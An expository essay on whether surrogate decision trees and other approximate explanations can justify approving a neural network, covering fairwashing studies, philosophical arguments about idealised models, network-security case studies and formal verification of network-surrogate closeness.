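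If a surrogate disagrees with the network at rate ε and the smaller group's share of the population is w, the surrogate can understate the gap by as much as ε/w. Small groups are therefore the easiest to misrepresent. This may also explain why the credit default result is less striking than it looks. The original models had approval gaps of only 2 or 3 points, so hiding half the gap took very few disagreements. In the reoffending data, where the gaps were 24 to 28 points, the loss of fidelity was larger.

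When Aïvodji and colleagues tested these surrogates on people whose data had not been used to fit them, fidelity and apparent fairness stayed about the same. One surrogate that imitated an income-predicting neural network with 95% fidelity also agreed with three other kinds of model between 93% and 95% of the time. A reviewer who checks an old surrogate against an updated network could therefore see a reassuringly stable score. The new people came from the same population, though, so these tests were much easier than tests under unfamiliar conditions, where trees and networks tend to disagree.

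In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues propose comparing the surrogate's errors across groups. The lender's surrogate approves every applicant the network approves, in both the majority and the minority. But it also approves 33% of the minority applicants the network refuses, and none of the majority applicants the network refuses. An auditor can detect this difference using only the two models' decisions and the group labels.

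An honest surrogate can also make a network look fairer than it is. Suppose T is 90% and F is 10% in both groups. The surrogate then approves 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the majority and 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of the minority, so the gap is 16 points instead of the network's 20. Whenever T and F are the same in both groups, the surrogate's gap is (T − F) times the network's. If T or F differs between the groups, an honest surrogate may understate the gap by more or exaggerate it.

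The protection depends on how much difference between the groups the auditor tolerates. In one reoffending test, the original model had a gap of 21.4 points. A developer who knew about the check could still present a surrogate with no gap under a lenient limit, but could only reduce the gap to 10.7 points when the limit was halved. The auditor also has to know which groups to compare. For a controller, these are the different kinds of emergency.

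### Agreeing on answers for different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines when researchers can study an openly available language model to learn about one whose internals are secret. It compares agreement on answers with agreement on reasons. The surrogates were other language models which, unlike a surrogate tree, had not been fitted to imitate the target.

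In one study, researchers gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the answer shifted, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated r², a squared correlation that equals 1 when one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. For the effects of deleting single words, it was 0.168.

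Part of that gap comes from the questions, because two models that both know the right answer will agree on it however they reached it. Chlenski and colleagues found that the two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 for questions whose correct answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 for those whose correct answer was "no". When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on the reasons than on the answers. The study therefore shows that a high overall score for answers can coexist with weak agreement on what the answers depend on, but it doesn't establish that models always agree more on answers than on reasons. The ICML abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* calls agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for drawing conclusions about a closed model's workings.

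A surrogate's reasons may be more reliable when a single sentence gives the strongest support to the answer. In one pair, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B stood in for OpenAI's GPT-4o and had to identify the sentence that influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of cases where a single sentence gave the strongest support, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. In the remaining cases it succeeded 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not predict when it would succeed.

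Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the specific claim people want to make with it. For the bail classifier, that would mean changing a defendant's recorded race and comparing how the outputs of the classifier and the surrogate change.

### Which kinds of review this undermines

A surrogate tree gives reviewers the weakest evidence when they want to judge the network's reasons. A tree that leaves out race doesn't show that the network ignores race, because another tree with nearly the same fidelity might include it. The tree is also weak evidence of how the network will treat new kinds of cases, because equally faithful trees can give different predictions for them.

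The choice of tree affects predictions about ordinary cases much less. Fidelity directly measures their accuracy, regardless of who chose the tree or why. A tree with 98% fidelity also gives the overall frequency of each action to within 2 percentage points. If the hospital wants to know roughly how often the robot stops on an ordinary day, it hardly matters which of the faithful trees the developers picked.

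Trees remain useful for debugging too, because developers looking for faults in their own network have no reason to pick a flattering tree. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish such cooperative settings from those where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Their examples are explanations of single decisions, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". For a typical credit model that used 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for every individual. A lender that doesn't want a customer to challenge a refusal can choose the one that is hardest to dispute.

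Approval usually falls between these settings. The developers and the hospital both want a safe robot, but the developers also want to finish the review. If the developers chose the tree, an alarming rule in it is therefore stronger evidence than a reassuring one, although reviewers should still check whether the network's behavior matches the rule.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

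The simplest safeguard is for an independent party to extract the tree. Suppose 2% of the sufficiently faithful trees would make a dangerous network look safe. A developer who grows 100 trees at random and looks through them has an 87% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who grows a single tree, with the sample, size limit and random seed fixed beforehand, has a 2% chance of getting one by accident.

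The auditor needs to be able to run the network, but doesn't need to see its weights. Even a million queries per test would be feasible for a small network. Choosing the states is harder, because they usually come from a simulator the developer built. If the developer also decides where the simulated runs start, the extraction is only partly independent. Every tree will also miss whatever the simulator leaves out.

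Developers can also choose among networks. *Equally Good, Yet Different*, a 2026 study of automated machine learning, introduces the term "explanation hackability" for the case where models with near-equal performance support conflicting accounts of which inputs matter. A developer could train 50 networks and submit the one whose tree looks best. This might select a network that behaves sensibly, or one whose bad behavior is hard to see in a tree. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), whether auditors can detect this kind of selection depends on how much access they have. Auditors should at least ask the developer how many networks it trained and why it submitted this one.

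Even an independent auditor can grow a tree that is misleading by chance, so the auditor should grow several trees and compare them. A rule that appears in 19 of 20 trees is less likely to be an accident of the sample. If two trees choose different actions for the same state, at least one is wrong about the network, and running the network in that state shows which. These disagreements give reviewers specific situations to test, which a single tree can't provide.

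The auditor can also search for the least favorable tree that is still faithful enough. Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the range of unfairness among surrogates at each level of fidelity and found a wider range for the income data than for the reoffending data. A narrow range would mean the choice of surrogate matters little. If the range runs from harmless to unacceptable, reviewers cannot decide from the tree alone and need other evidence. Comparing trees still fails if they all miss the same problem. In a corridor with only standard crates, 20 trees might all test distance because the program happens to try that measurement first.

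Reviewers can often get a more direct answer by querying the network themselves than by studying a surrogate tree. Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner has enough access to test explanations properly, it is usually better to test the decisions. To find out whether the bail classifier uses race, a reviewer can take a few hundred defendants' records, change only the race, and count how many predictions change. This test can miss a classifier that relies on a substitute for race, such as a postcode, so the reviewer would also have to compare outcomes between groups.

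Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that efficient querying cannot find some hidden behaviours, so a tree built from queries cannot show them either. The main difficulty in finding ordinary faults is knowing what to query, and a set of competing trees can help. If one tree tests distance and another tests image width, reviewers have a reason to put a drip stand in the corridor and see whether the robot stops.

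## Whether an approximate explanation can justify trust

A tree small enough to read will almost always give a different output from its network on some inputs. Rudin concludes that such a tree cannot justify trust in the network. Some philosophers of science reply that scientists learn a great deal from models they know are inaccurate. Much of the dispute depends on whether reviewers can find out where the tree differs from the network.

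### Rudin's argument

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time. Rudin's argument, set out in steps, is:

1. The surrogate is right about the network in 90% of cases and wrong in the other 10%.
2. People who rely on it cannot know for certain whether it is right in a given case.
3. So they cannot trust the surrogate.
4. If they cannot trust the surrogate, they cannot trust the network it is supposed to explain.

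Rudin also poses a dilemma for anyone who tries to justify trust by making the explanation more faithful. A completely faithful explanation would equal the network, so nobody would need the network. Any explanation that still leaves a use for the network must therefore be wrong somewhere.

The dilemma holds for a tree meant to copy everything the network does, but reviewers often care about one property. For example, "The robot stops whenever an obstacle is nearer than 2 metres" could be completely true of a network, yet nobody could run a robot on that sentence alone, because it leaves out steering and everything else the robot does in a clear corridor. The dilemma therefore doesn't rule out a perfectly accurate statement about one property. A surrogate tree provides such a statement only if someone shows that its errors don't affect that property.

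Step 2 is true of reviewers who have only the tree and its overall score. Developers who can run both models on a state can check whether the models agree. With 10,000 recorded states and 90% fidelity, they can list the 1,000 disagreements and see which leaves of the tree they fall in. If all 1,000 fall in two leaves that control how the robot parks, the tree's rule for nearby obstacles is much more faithful to the network than the overall score suggests.

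Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that people can check an explanation of a black box only against other proxies, and so must trust it blindly. This claim seems too strong for a tree's predictions about actions, because anyone with access to the network can test them. It is closer to the truth for states on which nobody has run the network.

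Step 4 is the weakest. A bad explanation adds little to what reviewers already know about the network, and they may have other reasons to trust it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Trust here means expecting the model to fulfil a "contract", which specifies its inputs, its tasks and what counts as success. If testers can draw many independent samples from the conditions in the contract, they can measure the model's performance directly.

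It is hard to accept that testing is sufficient when the contract covers conditions that testers can't sample, such as a fire during a power cut. Shen answers that people then have to infer the model's behaviour from whatever other evidence they have, and grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when a contract is vague. A surrogate tree could be part of that evidence, but it would be an odd choice as the only evidence.

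### The COMPAS score

Rudin also objects that a surrogate with nearly perfect fidelity may use different inputs from the model it approximates. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, to COMPAS. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

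In the bail study, surrogates hid a classifier's use of race. Here a surrogate may have suggested a use of race that did not exist. A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, giving 9 points at age 20, 2 points at 30 and 1 point at 40. Group A consists of equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds, and everyone in group B is 30. Now consider this linear formula:

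score = 2 − 0.4 × (age − 30) + 3 if the person is in group A.

The formula gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 for the 20-year-olds, 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 for the 40-year-olds and 2 for group B. It reproduces every score exactly, but it adds 3 points for group membership, which the real score ignores. The real score falls steeply and then levels off. A straight line can't do that, so the group term makes up the difference.

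Anyone who could run the real score would find the mistake by changing only a person's group. Outsiders usually can't run a proprietary score. Rudin proposes calling approximate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### Inaccurate models in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalization objection, which says that a surrogate probably doesn't provide much understanding because it works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientific models have the same two features. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, but it is roughly accurate in many conditions, and people who learn it understand gases better.

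Fleisher's main example of a surrogate is LIME, a method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear formula to the black box's outputs on slightly altered versions of the input. LIME once showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The formula was nothing like the classifier's calculation, but it identified a factor the classifier relied on.

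The ideal gas law is safe to use partly because physicists know where it fails. The van der Waals equation corrects it for the size and mutual attraction of the molecules. For carbon dioxide at 25 °C and atmospheric pressure, the two equations differ by about 0.4%. At a fiftieth of the volume, the ideal law gives 50 bar and the corrected equation about 40. An engineer can therefore decide in advance whether the simple law is good enough for a particular tank. A reviewer can't make that judgment from a fidelity score of 98%, because the score is an average that doesn't show which states have the errors.

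*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes this condition explicit. It accepts imperfect explanations provided that people keep an "awareness of departure", meaning that they recognise where and how the explanation differs from the model. Rudin's second step is that people lack this knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, and whether a particular tree can justify trust is largely an empirical question about how thoroughly someone has mapped its errors.

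The same paper argues that a readable model is only an approximation of the world, so accepting one is much like accepting a surrogate for a black box. But the two differ for approval, because if the hospital deployed the tree, the reviewers would know what the robot was going to do, even though the tree might be wrong about the corridor. If the hospital deploys the network, the network may be wrong about the corridor, and the tree may also be wrong about what the network will do.

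### When a simplification misleads

Some simplifications do damage. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch government institute's model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This shortcut saved computing time but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it.

Sullivan separates good simplifications from deceptive ones with a rule from the philosophy of science, that a simplification should distort only the factors that make no difference to the result being explained. The ideal gas law satisfies this rule at low pressure, where physicists can add the molecular interactions back as corrections and see that they are tiny. Sullivan examines two leading families of explanation methods, those that rank inputs by importance (including LIME) and those that look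 for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and finds that both often break the rule. Fleisher had argued that methods that rank inputs satisfy it, but he also concedes that these methods often disagree with one another and may be poorly supported in many of their current uses. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from working.

Sullivan doesn't assess surrogate trees in detail, but the rule is easy to apply to the corridor robot. A tree that leaves out which way the robot turns after stopping doesn't distort anything that matters for the stopping rule. If a tree instead replaces the obstacle's image width with its distance, it distorts the factor that decides whether the robot stops, even though it might have the same fidelity as the first tree.

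Fleisher's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than approval requires. He argues that an approximate explanation can provide understanding, which comes in degrees. A student who knows the ideal gas law has some understanding of why a balloon expands, but not enough to certify a high-pressure tank. Similarly, reviewers can learn something true about a network from a surrogate tree without learning enough to approve the network.

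### Toy models as tools

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez defends small trees and rule lists by comparing them with toy models, the very simple models that scientists use to get a first grasp of a complex subject. Páez's earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), had already treated surrogates' resemblance to scientific models as a point in their favour.

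Páez denies that surrogate trees are idealisations of either of the usual kinds. Scientists adopt some idealisations only until better mathematics or faster computers let them put the missing detail back, but a tree with all its detail restored would become the network it was meant to explain. Other idealisations strip a phenomenon down to its true causes. But many different trees can imitate the same network about equally well, so we can't assume that any one of them isolates those causes.

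Páez concludes that a toy surrogate is a tool whose value depends on what particular people can do with it. They understand the network if they can use it successfully and correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Páez requires that the surrogate approximate the network's performance reasonably well and that user studies confirm that the intended users can understand it.

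The developers could test reviewers by describing 50 states, asking whether the robot will stop in each, and marking their answers against the network's output. Marking them against the tree's output would show only whether the reviewers can read the tree. The choice of states also matters in this test, because the reviewers would be right about the network's response to crates but wrong about its response to the drip stand.

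The tool view works better for some users than for others. Páez discusses a tree that imitates a model of diabetes risk and argues that developers, doctors, patients and the system's examiners can all benefit from it. Developers can use it to look for bugs. But Páez acknowledges that a surrogate is not guaranteed to use exactly the same features as its target, which is a serious problem for examiners, who want to know whether the model uses unlawful or unethical criteria.

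The same gap affects Páez's suggestion that toy surrogates could help organisations comply with Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article requires organisations that automate decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Fleisher holds that the reasons given to someone for a decision must be true. A lender that blames a refusal on low income when something else drove it has not properly explained the refusal. By that standard, a tree that predicts nearly every refusal from the wrong inputs would not properly explain those refusals.

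### Rejecting is easier than approving

If the hospital's reviewers find a rule in a tree such as "drive on if the floor is wet and the obstacle is nearer than half a metre", the developers can test the network in exactly that situation. If the network does drive on, that proves it sometimes misbehaves. But if the reviewers find nothing wrong with the tree, the developers have no particular situation to test, and no number of good runs would prove that the network never misbehaves.

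A tree without bad rules is still some evidence that the network is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 networks have a serious fault, and the trees show it in half of those 20 but also mistakenly show a bad rule for a tenth of the sound networks.

| | Tree shows a bad rule | Tree looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty networks | 10 | 10 |
| 80 sound networks | 8 | 72 |

Of the 82 networks whose trees look fine, 10 are faulty, so seeing such a tree lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 20% to about 12%. The reviewers have no obvious way to lower it further. Of the 18 networks whose trees show a bad rule, 10 (56%) are faulty, and the reviewers can identify them by running each of the 18 in the state its tree describes.

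The eight false alarms also matter, because a tree can have faults that its network lacks. In the toy version of Pong, the tree lost when the ball started near the edge of the screen, but the network did not. Rejecting a network because of an untested rule in its tree is therefore as unjustified as approving it because the rules look sensible.

### Three bytes and a thousand attacks

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a tool that extracts decision trees from models used to classify internet traffic. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, they state that finding a single learned shortcut of the kind they look for proves a model untrustworthy, but finding none does not show that it is trustworthy.

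Trustee fits many trees to random samples of the data, adding the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. It then prunes that tree to the few branches that handle most of the data. It repeats this process several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. An expert reads this tree and tests anything suspicious on the original model.

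One of the models was a neural network that classifies traffic as VPN (sent through an encrypted tunnel) or ordinary, using 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee produced a tree with only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that matched all of the network's classifications on the test cases. None of these bytes relates to encryption. All the recordings of ordinary traffic began with a type of header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, and this header shifted all the later bytes. As a result, byte 49 was a code for the transmission protocol in recordings without the header, but part of a machine's hardware address in recordings with it.

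Jacobs and colleagues then altered the bytes and ran the network again. The table gives its F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms and lower otherwise.

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

If the network had followed the tree's rules, changing the three bytes would have made it misclassify every VPN session. It made no difference at all. A tree with perfect fidelity was wrong about which bytes the network needed. But the suspicion it raised, that the network relied on accidents of how the traffic was recorded, held up when the researchers altered whole ranges of bytes. (Scrambled bytes also look unlike real traffic, which may account for part of the fall.)

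The second case shows what could have happened if someone had approved a model because of its tree. Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back pieces of its memory. The model, a random forest rather than a neural network, detected the attack perfectly in the usual test data, which contained as few as three examples of it. The pruned tree first checked whether the server had sent an unusually large packet. That is a reasonable sign of Heartbleed, so a reviewer might well have approved the model.

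Jacobs and colleagues removed packet size from the data and repeated the analysis. The total time between the server's packets now separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between messages. So the researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that had the same packet sizes but closed the connection each time. The forest caught none of these attacks, although the tree's first rule would still have caught them.

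In a third case, a model with an F1 score of 0.999 used a counter in each packet that reflected where the attacking machines were and which operating system they ran. Its average score on traffic from a university campus was 0.282. The researchers could have discovered this failure without a tree by running the model on campus traffic, but the tree provided a possible explanation for it. The tree contributed more in the Heartbleed case, where the researchers used the analysis to decide which new attacks to generate.

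These examples are good evidence that trees can help people find faults, but much weaker evidence that a model is sound when its tree looks fine. Jacobs and colleagues chose models whose code and data were public, warn that their findings are not representative, and list a suspected fault for all seven models they examined. Their study therefore can't show how often a model is sound when its tree looks fine. The pruning is also designed for finding faults. It discards branches that handle few examples, which they consider safe to ignore when looking for a model's main shortcuts. A safety reviewer would want to see some of those branches because they may handle rare emergencies.

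### Saying which questions the tree can answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. A standard statistical analysis, which did not correct for the many comparisons it made, reported brain regions that responded to human emotions. The paper argues that interpretability research has similar problems, since several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

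Its proposal is to treat every explanation as a surrogate that answers a stated set of questions. Researchers would specify three things: a distribution μ of questions about the network, the set of explanations they are willing to consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q), with questions q drawn from μ.

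Fidelity is a special case. Every question has the form "what does the network do in state s?", with s drawn from the review distribution. The permitted explanations are trees up to a certain size, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. L(e) is then the disagreement rate, ε.

A surrogate's error can vary greatly from one question to another. In the invented example about age, the linear formula predicts a person's score with no error, but it is off by 3 points when predicting the score that person would get in the other group. For the corridor robot, three similar-sounding questions about the tree's accuracy have different answers.

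| Question about the network | Comparison that answers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do when it meets a standard crate? | Actions of tree and network on fresh crate runs | The tree is right |
| Does it respond to an obstacle's distance or its width? | Actions after changing one and holding the other fixed | The tree is wrong |
| Does it stop for every obstacle within 2 metres? | A search for any obstacle it fails to stop for | The drip stand is a counterexample |

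When several explanations have equally low error, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. In the corridor case, that would mean reporting both the distance tree and the width tree. A developer could still choose questions that suit a favourite tree, but under the framework they must disclose those questions.

The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Developers could test their review process in a similar way by including a few trees extracted from untrained networks. If the reviewers approve those trees too, their approval of the real one gives little reason to trust the deployed network.

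An approval that reads "the reviewers inspected the tree and found the robot safe" omits the conditions tested and the limits of the result. A better one for the hospital would be: "In 299 independent states from corridors containing only standard crates, at speeds up to 1 metre per second, the tree and the network always chose the same action. This supports using the tree to predict the network's actions in such states, with an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. We have not established which measurements the network uses or whether it stops for other obstacles." A ward manager would then know to ask for another test before leaving a drip stand in the corridor.

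## Proving that the network stays close to what was approved

The network and the tree agreed on 299 sampled states, but none of those states contained a drip stand, so the test could not show whether they would agree when one was present. A proof can cover every state in a region, including states nobody thought to test. If the tree is safe with some margin for error, and the network never departs from the tree by more than that margin, the network is safe too.

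### Safety with a margin

Suppose that actions are numbers, such as speeds or steering angles, so that one action can be close to another. Let T(s) and N(s) be the actions of the tree and the network in state s. Let δ be the margin, and let R be a region of states that contains no unsafe ones. The theorem has two conditions:

- Margin: from every state s in R, any action within δ of T(s) keeps the system in R until the next decision.
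- Closeness: in every state s in R, N(s) is within δ of T(s).

If both hold, a run that starts in R stays safe for as long as the network is in control. The proof is by induction over decisions:

1. The run starts in R.
2. Assume that the system is in R at decision t. By the closeness condition, the network's action there is within δ of the tree's. By the margin condition, that action keeps the system in R until decision t + 1.
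3. The system is therefore in R at every decision and between decisions, and R contains no unsafe states.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the horizon or the review distribution. It is as good for a million decisions as for one, whereas the H × ε bound weakens with each decision. How the network would act outside R doesn't matter, because it never leaves R. But the closeness condition allows no exceptions in R, however rare.

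A safe tree can still fail the margin condition. Suppose the hospital robot's tree sets the speed ten times a second, choosing 1 metre per second if the nearest obstacle is more than 2 metres away and zero otherwise. With the tree in control, the robot stops in time. But if δ is 0.05 metres per second, a network within the margin could drive the robot forward at that speed whenever the tree outputs zero, and the robot would hit an obstacle 2 metres away after 40 seconds. The tree would pass if it reversed at 0.1 metres per second instead of stopping, because every speed within 0.05 of that also moves the robot backwards. The robot could then cross the 2-metre line by at most 0.105 metres before backing away, so R could be all states with the obstacle at least 1.895 metres away.

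Another problem with this repaired tree is that its speed jumps from −0.1 to 1 at the 2-metre line, while the output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously. At the line, the network's speed must be at least 0.55 away from one of the tree's two speeds. In general, δ can't be smaller than half the largest jump between neighbouring leaves in R, and a margin that large would let the robot drive into the obstacle.

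The solution is to replace δ with a set of permitted actions for each state. Beyond 2 metres, the reviewers could permit any speed between −0.15 and 1.05, since slowing down early does no harm. At 2 metres or nearer, they would permit only speeds between −0.15 and −0.05. The proof works as before, and a network that slows down smoothly as it approaches the line can now satisfy the closeness condition.

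### How small errors add up

Small action errors can carry the network's run a long way from the tree's. Let e be the distance between the state the network has reached and the state the tree would have reached by then. If each step multiplies the existing distance by at most g, and the latest action error adds at most b, then after H steps

e ≤ b × (1 + g + g² + … + gᴴ⁻¹) = b × (gᴴ − 1)/(g − 1),

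or simply b × H when g is 1. The table shows this limit for b = 0.01.

| Growth factor g | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 2.09 | 26.1 |

A controller that steers back to the middle of a corridor shrinks earlier errors, so g is below 1 and the distance never exceeds 0.2. A leaning pole falls faster the further it leans, so without good correction g is above 1.

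The formula also shows how closely the network has to match the tree. If the tree's run stays at least 0.5 from any unsafe state for 50 steps, each step can add an error of up to 0.027 when g is 0.95, but only 0.0024 when g is 1.05. These limits are for the worst case, where every error pushes in the same direction. They also depend on the tree giving nearly identical actions for nearly identical states, which fails when the two runs are on opposite sides of a threshold.

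### What the closeness condition costs

The developers fitted a tree so that nobody would have to analyse the network, but proving the closeness condition requires analysing it anyway. This proof is still easier than proving the network safe directly, because it concerns only single decisions and doesn't require working out where the network's actions lead.

If each leaf of the tree holds a fixed number, the condition can be checked separately for each leaf. The leaf covers a box of states, and a verification program must show that the network's output stays within δ of the leaf's number throughout the part of the box that lies in R. One common method works through the network layer by layer, calculating outer limits on the values each unit can take for states in the box. If the final limits are too loose to settle whether the output stays within δ, the program cuts the box in half and checks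 each half. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use a method of this kind in *Revisiting Differential Verification* and note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in bad cases.

A program that can prove facts about the network may make the tree unnecessary. The developers could use the program to check directly that the robot always reverses when an obstacle is within 2 metres. The tree is more useful for properties of whole runs, because a proof about the robot's motion is much simpler with a few fixed speeds than with thousands of weights.

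### A polynomial in place of the tree

In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) divide the work in the same way but use a polynomial as the surrogate. They describe this as a form of knowledge distillation. A polynomial has no jumps, so it can follow a network more closely than a tree with fixed leaves.

They use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. For one measurement x between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d is

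B(x) = Σₖ N(k/d) × C(d, k) × xᵏ × (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to d and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With d = 1 this is the straight line between the network's outputs at 0 and 1.

The error bound depends on a number L, calculated from the weights, that limits how much the network's output can change per unit change in its input. The same limit holds for the polynomial. The calculation has three steps:

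1. Divide the box of states into a grid of small cells.
2. Run the network and the polynomial at the centre of each cell, and record the largest difference.
3. Add L times the diagonal of a cell. Between the centre of a cell and any other point in it, each function can change by at most L times half the diagonal.

The total limits the error at every point in the box, including those between the samples. This is stronger than a fidelity score from the same samples because it also uses L. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of measurements. If L is 10 and the box is 0.1 wide in every direction, limiting the third step's contribution to 0.001 takes about 2 million cells for two measurements and 16 trillion for four.

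A program called Flow* then calculates every state the system could reach if its action differed from the polynomial's by any amount up to the error bound. Huang and colleagues prove that these states include every state the system could reach under the network's control. They tested the method on several small systems, trying to prove that each would reach a goal region from a small set of starting states. Three of the systems had two state variables, and for each of these they tried four networks with 20 units per hidden layer. The method proved 9 of these 12 cases, taking between 2 and 53 minutes each, with error bounds from 0.001 to 0.021.

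In the other three cases, the calculated set of states became too large to prove anything, which doesn't mean that the networks failed. The size of the error bound alone did not decide the outcome. For one system, the method succeeded for a network with a bound of 0.0215 but failed for another with a smaller bound of 0.0194.

Reviewers couldn't approve these polynomials the way they approve a tree, because the program fits a new one at each control step for the states the system might be in by then. A proof covering 35 steps therefore involves 35 polynomials. The method shows that a proven error bound can extend a safety result from a surrogate to a network, but only for very small networks and with surrogates that people can't read.

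### When actions are discrete

If a controller picks from a list of actions, such as "drive on" and "stop", a margin δ can't measure how close two actions are. The simplest replacement for the closeness condition is exact agreement, N(s) = T(s) for every state s in R. The margin condition then only requires that the tree's own action always keep the system in R.

Showing that two models compute similar scores doesn't prove that they choose the same action. If one model gives "stop" a score of 0.501 and "drive on" 0.499, and the other gives the reverse, each score differs by only 0.002 but the actions differ. Teuber and colleagues therefore treat numerical closeness and agreement on the top-scoring action as separate properties. They prove that finding an input on which two ReLU networks disagree about the top action is also NP-complete.

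Engineers often validate a network and then remove some of its connections to make it smaller. VeryDiff checks whether the smaller network still behaves like the original. It passes a set of inputs through both networks together and tracks how much the two can differ at each layer. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved numerical closeness in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. The highest counts among the other tools were 121 and 150, respectively. *SimCert* (2026) uses a similar technique to compare a network with its compressed version.

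These tools work best when the two networks have similar weights. A tree has no layers to match with the network's, so tracking the difference layer by layer requires first rewriting the tree as a similar network.

Teuber and colleagues also say that exact agreement on the top action is typically impossible to prove over large regions, because removing connections always changes some decisions. They propose requiring agreement only where the original network's confidence, a number calculated from its scores, is above a threshold. For networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such claims and a leading general-purpose verifier proved 18. Some of these claims were very weak, since for three networks neither program could prove agreement below a confidence threshold of 99.99999%.

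Confidence is harder to use with a surrogate tree. In the pruning case, it comes from the network that engineers have already validated. For the hospital robot, it would come from the network awaiting approval, so the proof would leave out the states where that network is least certain.

Comparisons between different types of model are much less developed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a program can compare two decision trees efficiently by inspecting their leaves, but deciding whether one tree matches a whole ensemble of trees is already NP-hard. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) calculates the probability that a neural network and its surrogate, a small random forest, disagree near a given input. The researchers tested this around 100 inputs, so the results support claims about those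 neighbourhoods but not about a whole region R.

A readable tree will rarely match a network exactly, so a more realistic aim is to map every area where the two differ. The developers can then check the network's action in each area against the margin condition.

For the corridor robot, whose tree tests distance and whose network tests image width, the map has two areas. In one, the obstacle is more than 2 metres away but has an image width above 0.3, like a bed 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres. The network stops the robot where the tree would keep it moving, which loses time but is safe. In the other area, the obstacle is within 2 metres and has an image width of 0.3 or less. The network keeps the robot moving where the tree would stop it, and the drip stand is in this area. A reviewer with this map would reject the network without having to think of a drip stand first. But the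 map has to be complete, which also requires a proof about the network.

### A proof about a rebuilt model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applies this kind of reasoning to small parts of language models, called circuits, that each do one job. One job is to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Let C be the circuit, S a small surrogate network fitted to it, P a short readable program, and D a stated set of inputs. The proof needs two links:

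- S(x) = C(x) for every x in D
- P(x) = S(x) for every x in D

If the surrogate matches the circuit everywhere on D, and the program matches the surrogate there too, then the program describes the circuit's choices exactly on D. Checking the program against the surrogate establishes only the second match. A fidelity score only estimates the first.

Somani tested two programs in this way, and both agreed with all the examples used to fit them. For a bracket-counting task, an automatic solver proved that the program matched the surrogate throughout D. For the quotation task, it found a counterexample, an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark to close the quotation, but the circuit and the surrogate output a single one. If the double mark opens a quotation, the program is right and the circuit is wrong, so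 anyone who had approved the circuit after reading the program would have missed a fault.

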